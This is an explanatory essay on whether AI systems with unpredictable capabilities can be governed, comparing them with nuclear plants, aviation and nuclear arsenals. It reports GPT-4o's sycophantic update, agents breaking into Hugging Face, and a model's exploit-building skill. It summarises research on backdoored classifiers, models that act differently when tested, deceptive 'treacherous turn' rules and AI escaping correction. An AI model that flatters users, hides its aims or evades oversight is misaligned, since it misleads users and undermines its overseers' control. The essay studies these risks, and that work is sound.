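# Whether AI systems with unpredictable capabilities can be governed, and what the governing of complex institutions teaches

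## What unpredictable capabilities are, and what governing them would mean

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of data and can then carry out many different tasks, such as holding a conversation, writing software or analysing scientific results. Their developers choose the data, computing power and training method, but not each resulting ability. Some of these abilities are unexpected capabilities, meaning that developers did not foresee them before training, testing or use revealed them. Whether laws, companies and regulators can manage such a technology is partly a question for computer science and partly one for the older study of how people have run nuclear plants, airlines, bureaucracies and markets that no single person fully understood.

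### How a model acquires abilities that nobody specified

A general AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. An algorithm adjusts these weights during training, whereas a programmer writes the instructions that ordinary software follows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers make such a model. They first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples. With text, the usual task is to predict the next word, and after each error the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers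 refine the model, for instance by scoring its answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They test the result, connect it to filters, web search and a chat window, release it, and continue to modify it after release.

No one ever writes instructions for answering questions in Farsi or finding a flaw in a web browser. A network that predicts text well across court judgments, chemistry papers and computer code will have absorbed something about law, chemistry and programming. The designers learn how much by trying it out. They cannot yet tell by inspecting the weights, because there are billions or trillions of them and each piece of knowledge is spread across many. Bengio and colleagues consider existing techniques for explaining a model's outputs unreliable.

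The remaining method is testing, which can show that a model has a capability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, gives the example of an evaluator who runs 100 tests to show that a model is incapable of lying. One lie would be strong evidence that the model can lie, but 100 honest answers would not prove that it can't. Even if the tests were a random sample of everything the model will ever meet, 100 honest answers would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a lie in nearly 3 per cent of cases, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. The tests are not a random sample, because the testers devised them before the public used the model. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week. If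 each person had one conversation, a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about 700 times a week, and a laboratory running a few thousand tests would probably never see it.

### Surprises in ability, in behaviour and in use

People who call AI unpredictable may mean that a system's makers did not expect what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how its arrival affects society. The differences matter for governing AI because a test that catches one of these surprises can miss the others.

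Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example of a system with surprising capabilities. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had observed capabilities in the newly trained model that could reshape cybersecurity. The model could find weaknesses in software. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers were most concerned that it could also turn those weaknesses into working attack tools and chain the tools into a complete break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, independently confirmed much of this. Two years earlier, the best available models could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network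 access. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to a group of large technology and finance firms so that they could repair their software first.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, with no training on security tasks. Some improvement was still foreseeable, because the AI Security Institute had already recorded rapid progress across the field, and a model trained to write better code is likely to get better at breaking it too. But Anthropic had to measure how far the ability went, and the release decision depended on that measurement.

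An AI system can surprise people without gaining a new ability, because it can start using an existing one more readily. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several modifications that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreement. The company believed that together the modifications weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The standard tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update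 anyway because the trial users liked it. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it.

The same episode showed that the way people use a system can surprise its developer. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus of its safety work. ChatGPT's ability to discuss a divorce or a bereavement was already known, but how many people relied on it, and for what, had changed. Bengio and colleagues report something similar for "AI companion" apps, which now have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and less social contact. The evidence on mental health is mixed so far, and examining the model alone would not settle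 the question, because the effect depends on who the users are and what else is in their lives.

### The unexpected capabilities problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave regulators a name for this difficulty, the *unexpected capabilities problem*: "Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and ..." The paper is about "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Some of its co-authors later credited it with introducing the term "frontier" in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security.

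The argument that AI capabilities are unpredictable has three parts. First, as developers add computing power and data, a model's average error falls smoothly, but its skill at a particular task can rise abruptly. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and cannot be predicted from the smaller models' results, though they dispute how often this happens. Second, a general model might perform too many tasks to test one by one. Third, a model's abilities can change after release. Customers train it further on their own data. Users find better ways to ask questions, such as telling the model to reason step by step, which markedly improved its answers. Programmers connect it to search engines, calculators and other software, and the combination can do things the model could not do alone, without any change to its weights.

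Unpredictable capabilities are even harder to govern because developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and because models spread quickly through open publication, imitation or theft. A safeguard against a known danger may therefore do nothing about an unknown one, and by the time someone discovers the unknown danger, people whom no regulator can reach may already have copies of the model.

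Much product regulation assumes the opposite, that the hazards are known before sale. CeSIA's *Governance Foundations*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, says that regulators of technology usually take for granted that they can predict how people will use a product and with what effects, control the path of its development, and regulate its particular uses. A drug manufacturer, for example, names the illness, tests the drug on patients who have it, and applies for permission to sell it for that purpose. A general AI model has no single purpose to test against. Rules written for particular sectors, such as policing or power stations, bind identifiable users in a few sensitive places, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that a dangerous ability may become available to people nobody could have identified beforehand.

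The contrast with medicines is one of degree. Drugs also turn out to have side effects that trials missed, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to cover the whole life of a model, with risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny, monitoring afterwards and, for the riskiest activities, government licences like those airlines and drug makers need. Some of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so it matters that the paper acknowledges that regulation can entrench established companies.

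In 2023 the authors thought that models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities as dangerous as those they feared. That is now less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Although the companies had not confirmed this danger, they could no longer show that it was absent, which is again where testing is weak.

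### Frontier developers and agents

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, are closest to the problem. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outside scientists can seldom check the work by repeating it. The companies also run models internally that are more capable than any they sell. A rule that applies only once a model is on sale would not cover these models, even though employees and other software inside the company may have been using them for months.

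More and more of these systems are agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using software tools with little human direction. Developers build an agent by adding software that gives a model a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The model plans a step, takes it, examines the result and plans again. A person usually reads a chatbot's bad answer before anything happens, but an agent may already have sent a message or altered a file, so people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

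### Three standards for governing

An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles that shapes what people do. Examples include courts, safety inspectorates, stock exchanges and a company's procedure for approving a product launch. To govern an AI system is to steer it through rules, organisations and oversight. This definition doesn't specify how well the steering has to work, and people who disagree about whether AI can be governed often use different standards of success.

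Preventing serious harm is the most demanding standard, and the one that unexpected capabilities complicate most. To meet it, someone has to recognise a danger before it does damage or hold back any system whose dangers are unknown.

A less demanding standard is to keep failures rare and correctable. A failure is correctable if somebody notices it and the people in charge can stop the damage and remove the cause. OpenAI's handling of the sycophantic update roughly meets this standard. The company failed to prevent the fault, but it noticed the problem within days and restored the earlier version in about 24 hours.

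The remaining standard, surviving failures, concerns the society around the technology. Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to miss some incidents, so they describe measures that help a society cope with them, such as stronger critical infrastructure and institutions able to respond to new threats. Anthropic's decision to let software companies make repairs before similar models became widespread is partly an example of such a measure.

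Commercial aviation has met some of these standards while failing another. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Regulators had certified the aircraft, so the system twice failed to prevent serious harm. Yet authorities then grounded the type around the world, investigators established the cause, Boeing changed the software, and flying remained one of the safest ways to travel. Failures were rare and correctable, although the correction should have come before the second crash.

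Aviation has advantages that AI may lack. A crash is hard to overlook, it does not spread to other aircraft, and an authority can ground a fleet. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone may download, once people have copies. People can also learn from a failure only if it is small enough to leave them time to do so. If a single failure could be catastrophic, keeping failures rare and correctable is not much reassurance, and the aim has to be prevention again.

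People take five positions on whether AI can be governed, depending on which of these standards they apply and what they believe about the facts. One group takes governing to mean preventing serious harm, and holds that institutions cannot govern systems whose abilities they can neither predict nor match. Sociologists of industrial accidents apply the same standard and expect serious accidents even where everyone works conscientiously, because of the way complex organisations and machines interact. Researchers who have studied organisations with long safety records in hazardous work disagree, and argue that enough discipline can keep failures rare and correctable. A fourth group compares AI with bureaucracies and markets, which people have long steered without being able to predict them, and also counts AI as governable if institutions can correct its failures. A fifth group assumes that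 some failures will happen and asks whether society can survive them.

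## The view that such systems cannot be governed

People who hold this view are mostly thinking of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. They accept that companies can repair today's chatbots and that courts can punish careless firms. But they think nobody could establish in advance that a superintelligence was safe, and some offer mathematical proofs of this. Others argue on practical grounds that the first serious failure may leave no one able to fix it, so people should not build such a system at all.

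### The halting-problem argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) argues that a perfect guard for a superintelligent machine is impossible, even if somebody has already written down, in precise code, a reliable set of rules for preventing harm. Such a guard would examine the machine's program, R, and its input, D, which could be as complex as the state of the world. It would block the program if running it would harm people and allow it otherwise.

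The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single program can do this for all programs and inputs. Suppose someone had written a checker that could. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, loops for ever if the checker predicts a stop, and stops if the checker predicts a loop. The checker would be wrong about this second program, so no checker can be right about every program.

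Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would also solve the halting problem. They take any program T with any input I and build a new program, HaltHarm, that does two things in order. It runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then it runs a routine that harms people. The harmful routine starts only if T finishes. If a perfect checker called Harm existed, the following would hold for every T and I:

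Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with the checker could therefore find out whether T halts by placing T inside HaltHarm and checking the result for harm. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every T, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. The checker would have to settle the conjecture to correctly classify HaltHarm when it contains this T.

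The theorem is that no algorithm can always finish and correctly report, for every possible program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. The extension to superintelligence assumes that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program and that the machine's programming language contains at least one operation that harms people.

This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist who also believes that people cannot control advanced AI, accepts the proof "only for arbitrary programs". A regulator has to judge only the programs it reviews, and it can reject any that it cannot clear. An inspector who found a routine for releasing a pathogen at the end of HaltHarm would reject the program without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The Linux operating system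 already has a cautious checker of this kind. Linux lets users load small programs into its core only if the checker can establish that they will finish and will not touch forbidden memory. The checker does not have to judge every program correctly, but it does reject some harmless ones.

One of the paper's own examples now also shows that proofs about particular programs are possible, though they can quickly become very hard. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, out of all programs of a given, very small size, and no general method can identify one. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that the answer was unknown even for programs with five working states, because about 40 of them seemed to run for ever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.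 The general problem remains undecidable, and the group has already found a six-state program whose behaviour depends on an unsolved mathematical problem.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" accepts that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But it argues that a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input, and that existing proof methods cannot cope with this. That may well be right. Nobody today can prove that a network with billions of weights will never harm anyone, and nobody has defined harm precisely enough for such a proof. But these are limits of present engineering, which research might change. They don't follow from Turing's theorem, which applies just as much to phone apps. The paper acknowledges that people run billions of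 programs without any formal guarantee and are safe for practical purposes. It expresses doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but concedes that computability theory cannot answer that question.

### Abilities that nobody thought to look for

*On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) argues that the overseers of an advanced system will often lack a description of what they should be checking for. It calls a system monitorable if people can predict its behaviour well enough to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects, and to step in before they occur. Under its formal definition, for each possible input the monitor must name the subset of the system's possible advanced capabilities that could result. With only 20 possible capabilities, there are more than a million subsets to choose from. Monitorability is high only if the predictions are accurate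 for every input.

He has several reasons for thinking that no one can achieve this. Like Anderljung and colleagues, he argues that a larger model may have abilities that smaller ones lacked, and that other abilities may be discovered only after release. He adds that a system may behave differently under observation, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software reduced emissions only during tests. He also draws on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that some processes have no shortcut to their result, so an observer has to run every step to find out what happens.

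Yampolskiy also cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that a dishonest developer can train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, with a secret trigger. Anyone who knows the trigger can change the program's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. No efficient test can distinguish the sabotaged classifier from one without the trigger, and in the stronger version of the result, even full access to the code does not help. This is evidence that inspection has limits, although it concerns deliberate sabotage rather than abilities that arise by accident.

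The rest of the case is less rigorous. Yampolskiy writes that emergent properties cannot be detected beforehand "by definition", which makes the conclusion true of any emergent ability but leaves open how many real abilities are emergent. Some researchers argue that abilities that seem to appear suddenly already existed in a weaker form in smaller models. He replies that this doesn't help with capabilities nobody tests for. This is a good reply, since the AI Security Institute could follow the rise in hacking skill before Claude Mythos Preview only because it had been measuring hacking.

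Yampolskiy claims only that some capabilities will escape prediction, and he allows that people may be able to forecast particular ones. No regulator can therefore promise that there will be no surprises, but a surprise need not be catastrophic, and someone may catch it in time. Someone could accept Yampolskiy's claim and still want institutions to keep failures rare and correctable.

### Tests that fit too many explanations

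Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that testers would learn very little even if they knew what to look for and a model passed every test. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, he compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell people the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. A model following either rule would give the same answers before that date, so no test run before then could tell the two apart. For any finite set of tests, infinitely many rules agree on all of them and differ somewhere else, and Arvan infers that safety testing can offer at best an illusion of safety.

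He extends this to research that tries to read a model's goals from its internal workings, because those observations also come from a tiny share of the situations the model could meet. For instance, no language model has ever had real power over humanity. Researchers can have one simulate controlling critical infrastructure, but they have to hope it would behave the same way if the control were real.

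The same logic would rule out trusting surgeons and bridges. A surgeon with a spotless record may be following a rule to operate carefully only until next Tuesday. A bridge that has carried traffic for 50 years is consistent with infinitely many theories of steel, including some that predict it will collapse tomorrow. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in the 1950s with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but nobody expects the next one to be blue. Two explanations can fit the same data without being equally likely, and science and engineering depend on choosing between such explanations on other grounds.

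The argument is stronger if those other grounds are weaker for AI than for surgeons and bridges, and there is some reason to think they are. Engineers have a theory of steel that explains why a bridge should go on behaving as it has, but nobody has a comparable theory of how billions of weights produce a model's behaviour. People roughly understand one another because they share a biology and grew up among other people. Arvan reports that language models, unlike bridges, can recognise tests and give the answers likely to satisfy the experimenters. If so, good results are weak evidence about behaviour outside the tests. A developer may also run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same hidden fault, whereas a surgeon is one person. These differences are matters of degree, and research could change some of them. They support placing little trust in testing, but they don't prove that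 testing is worthless.

Arvan thinks society can still get adequate behaviour from AI, but only as it does from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. This is a familiar form of governing. It works on people partly because no individual is stronger than everyone else together, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry most that this might not remain true of AI.

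### A failure with no second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on how developers train models rather than on a theorem. Training produces behaviour that scores well in training, but gives no one direct control over what the system will pursue elsewhere. They compare this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but whose descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI would similarly end up with aims its makers never chose. Almost any such aim would be easier to achieve if people could not switch the system off or compete with it for resources, and a system far more capable than people could prevent them from doing either.

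Engineers normally learn from unwelcome surprises, as Boeing did after the 737 MAX crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't rely on this method, because they can experiment only on systems too weak to overpower them, and their solution has to work on the first system that is strong enough. If it fails, nobody will be in a position to investigate. They compare the task with launching a space probe. Engineers test probes thoroughly on the ground and still lose some, because conditions in space are different and nobody can go up to make repairs. Probe designers also understand the physics involved, while AI developers have no mature science of how their systems work.

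The main disagreement is over how much people can learn from weaker systems. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers must succeed on the first attempt that really matters, but denied that earlier failures teach them nothing about how to do so. If capabilities increase gradually, models just below the dangerous level should show many of the same faults while people can still correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even a small last step makes the system able to escape control, and that this change could itself alter its behaviour, so good behaviour before that step is limited evidence of how the system will behave afterwards.

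No one can settle this by observation yet, because no system has been able to permanently defeat every attempt to correct it. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit both accounts, since models did things their developers did not intend, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but people have so far been able to investigate and respond. The argument does establish that if a system could permanently defeat correction, prevention would be the only standard that matters. How much weight to give the argument depends on how likely such a system is and how much warning would come first.

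### Proposals to halt or ban

For anyone who accepts the argument, the obvious policy is not to build the system. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave similar advice about nuclear weapons and nuclear power, for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI. The treaty would put the most powerful computer chips in monitored facilities, forbid anyone to keep more than about eight of the best 2024 chips outside them, and commit governments to shutting down illegal data centres, by force if necessary.

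A milder version reached the United States Congress in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, in a statement that also accused AI companies of failing to act on their promises to pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom has the same aim.

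The American bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the training and modification of "advanced" AI, which the House bill generally defines as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and obtain its approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some offenders could face 20 years in prison.

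*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes such restrictions. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, calls a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and raise productivity. Other opponents ask what a pause in one country would achieve if China carried on. Sanders replies that the two countries should negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons, and the bill would direct a new department to seek international agreements.

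A more awkward objection for people who think AI ungovernable is that somebody has to govern the ban. The department would need to detect forbidden work, inspect models and order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems, the last of which is described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also have to recognise a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general procedure can do this either, because a theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. In practice the department would rely on tests, which have the weaknesses Yampolskiy and Arvan describe, and it might learn that a system was illegal only after a company had built it.

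The bill's wording already shows the difficulty. Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the version introduced three weeks later, a system must exceed human performance to qualify. The bill also prohibits what it calls precursor characteristics, including the capacity to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban.

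Supporters of a halt can answer part of this. Inspectors can enforce a limit on computing power without predicting what a model will do. They need to find out who is running tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks at a time, which is closer to counting missiles. Under the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, each side destroyed its intermediate-range missiles while the other's inspectors watched. A breach of a halt may also be correctable, unlike the escape of a superintelligence, because a government that discovers an illegal training run in its second week can still stop it.

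But computing power is only a rough measure of a model's ability. Better training methods let developers get the same performance from fewer operations, and new software can make an existing model more capable without further training. The House bill would have the department's head adjust the threshold every year, so officials would have to keep judging how much computing is dangerous. If that amount fell far enough, developers would no longer need a large data centre, and inspectors would have much more trouble finding them. A halt therefore depends on institutions that can track a changing technology and enforce rules across borders for as long as the danger lasts. This is a narrower task than controlling a superintelligence, but people who doubt that institutions can govern AI still have to explain why institutions would succeed at it.

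## The view that organisations running them will have serious accidents

A ban on superintelligence would still leave many less capable AI systems in use, and some sociologists would expect a few of them to fail badly even if none could outwit people. They base this on nuclear reactors, chemical plants and spacecraft, which had disastrous accidents even though their engineers understood the science far better than anyone understands a large neural network.

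Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the best-known statement of this view. Perrow, an outsider to the industries he wrote about, argued that some systems will have serious accidents even when people do their jobs well. He focused more on how the parts of a system fit together than on the mistakes of owners, designers and operators.

### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Perrow sorts systems by two properties. One is how their parts affect one another. On an assembly line the interactions are linear. Each station hands its work to the next, so when one breaks down, everybody can see which it is and what is piling up behind it. In a chemical plant, a single heater may serve two otherwise unconnected tanks. A fault in one tank can then upset the other, and operators who see only dials may look for the cause in the wrong place. Perrow calls this interactive complexity, meaning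 that parts can affect one another in ways nobody designed or can readily see.

The other property is tight coupling, which means that processes follow one another so fast or so rigidly that there is no slack to stop a failure spreading. A runaway chemical reaction, for example, continues while staff decide what to do. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since it can postpone a lecture. Perrow remarks that universities even value unexpected interactions, unlike schools that teach typing.

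The two properties give four kinds of system, and Perrow thought that each kind suited a different distribution of authority.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways: central command | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions: central command and local judgement at once |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices: either will do | Universities, research firms: local judgement |

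Complex systems need local judgement because no rule book covers unforeseen combinations of faults. The people nearest the trouble have to be free to investigate and improvise. Tightly coupled systems need central command because there is no time to consult, and one person's improvisation may immediately disturb somebody else's part of the plant. So staff must carry out drilled responses without arguing. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators would have to obey at once and also think for themselves. Perrow believed that no organisation could do both, but researchers who study organisations with long safety records disagree.

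Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it follows from a system's interactive complexity and tight coupling, even if such accidents are rare. He compared this to death, which is normal for people although each person dies only once.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated it, and then *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

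In a plant of this type, water circulates through the reactor and carries heat to steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils and drives the turbine. At about four in the morning, a minor fault in the equipment that purified this second supply stopped its pumps. Emergency pumps started automatically, but no water got through, because maintenance workers had left a valve closed on each of the two pipes. Lights on the control panel showed this, but according to *Organizational Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023), a yellow maintenance tag was hanging over them.

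Nothing was carrying the heat away, so pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, when it meant only that the valve had received the signal to shut. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

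An automatic system began to pump in emergency water, and the operators cut it back. Their gauges did not directly show how much water covered the reactor's core, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank. That level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water out. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely. They were following a sensible rule in a situation its writers had not foreseen, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and little radiation escaped.

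Perrow blamed the system rather than the operators. Each failure was small, several had a backup, and nobody understood the combination until long afterwards. But part of it was foreseeable. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning had reached Three Mile Island by March 1979. This looks less like an inevitable result of the plant's design than a result of the company losing track of what its own staff knew.

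### Which systems to give up

Perrow thought people should abandon only some of the systems in the dangerous quadrant. He weighed how many people an accident could kill against the benefits of the technology and the cost of doing without it. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He would have restricted genetic-engineering research and some shipping, where he thought the benefits justified some risk, but less than people were taking. He would have tolerated and improved chemical plants, aviation and mining.

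Late in his career he softened the first of these judgements, saying in IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* that he had come to believe nuclear plants could be made safer than he had thought. This concession is important because it implies that design and management can make a system somewhat safer.

### Why extra safeguards disappoint

Perrow argued that the safeguards usually added after an accident, such as alarms, backup pumps and automatic shutdowns, are also parts that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Its builders had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

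Backups also add less safety than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut, that disables both. This happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time. Each safeguard also fails on its own 0.009 of the time, so these separate failures coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 time in 900, which is about eleven times the first estimate. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness only lowers the figure to about 1 in 1,000, when the simple calculation would give 1 in a million.

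In November 1961, such a shared cause cut United States Air Force headquarters off from the radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The lines were supposed to be independent, but the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation recounts that they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) applied this reasoning to guards at nuclear sites, whose numbers many American experts wanted to increase after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Besides shared causes, Sagan pointed to shirking and overconfidence. Guards may assume that a colleague will deal with the problem, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) tested these three hypotheses by simulating a simple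 security force. In the simulation, shared causes could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence did not have that effect.

Safeguards can still be worth adding. In the example above, a second safeguard cut failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 900. Bunn writes in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's argument about guards is a reason to think carefully about numbers, but doesn't establish that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Dulac and colleagues say that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one kind of engineering remedy. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or build in more time to react. These changes often make a system simpler. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting every possible cause, as shipbuilders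 do when they provide lifeboats.

### A test on nuclear weapons

Perrow built his theory largely from accidents that had already happened, so Sagan looked for a case that seemed to count against it. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. If disciplined organisations can run hazardous technology safely, the arsenal should have provided good evidence of it. Sagan went through military records of the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and later alerts to see whether good management explained the safety record.

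He found a series of near misses. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a long-range missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch when the Cuban crisis began in October 1962. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile on schedule. Each unit was following its own plan, and apparently nobody considered how a launch from that base might look to Moscow. Two days later, radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida from Cuba. A satellite had come over the horizon just as a training tape of a simulated attack was running, and for several minutes the operators could not tell the two apart.

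The B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 was itself a safeguard. The United States kept an armed bomber circling there so that, if communications failed, its crew could report whether the radar station below was intact. A fire broke out on board, and the aircraft came down a few miles from the station with four nuclear bombs. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the station, commanders would have lost both the radar and the bomber meant to check on it, as they would have expected in a surprise attack. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that the United States ended such flights the next day.

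Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better than its rival. A defender of the military could reply that no near miss became a war, and that a well-run organisation ought to abolish the flights within a day, as happened here. Whether a near miss counts as a success depends on how close it came and what stopped it. Hellman compares the arsenal's record to a coin that has always landed on the same side. That record is less reassuring because the coin teetered on its edge in 1962, when the odds of war were between one in three and even by President Kennedy's later estimate. Near misses are therefore evidence of risk, but they can't be used to calculate it precisely.

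### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The engineers responsible for the space shuttle Challenger had more than four years to understand what was going wrong, compared with minutes for the operators at Three Mile Island. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why that was not enough. She rejected the popular explanation that NASA managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule.

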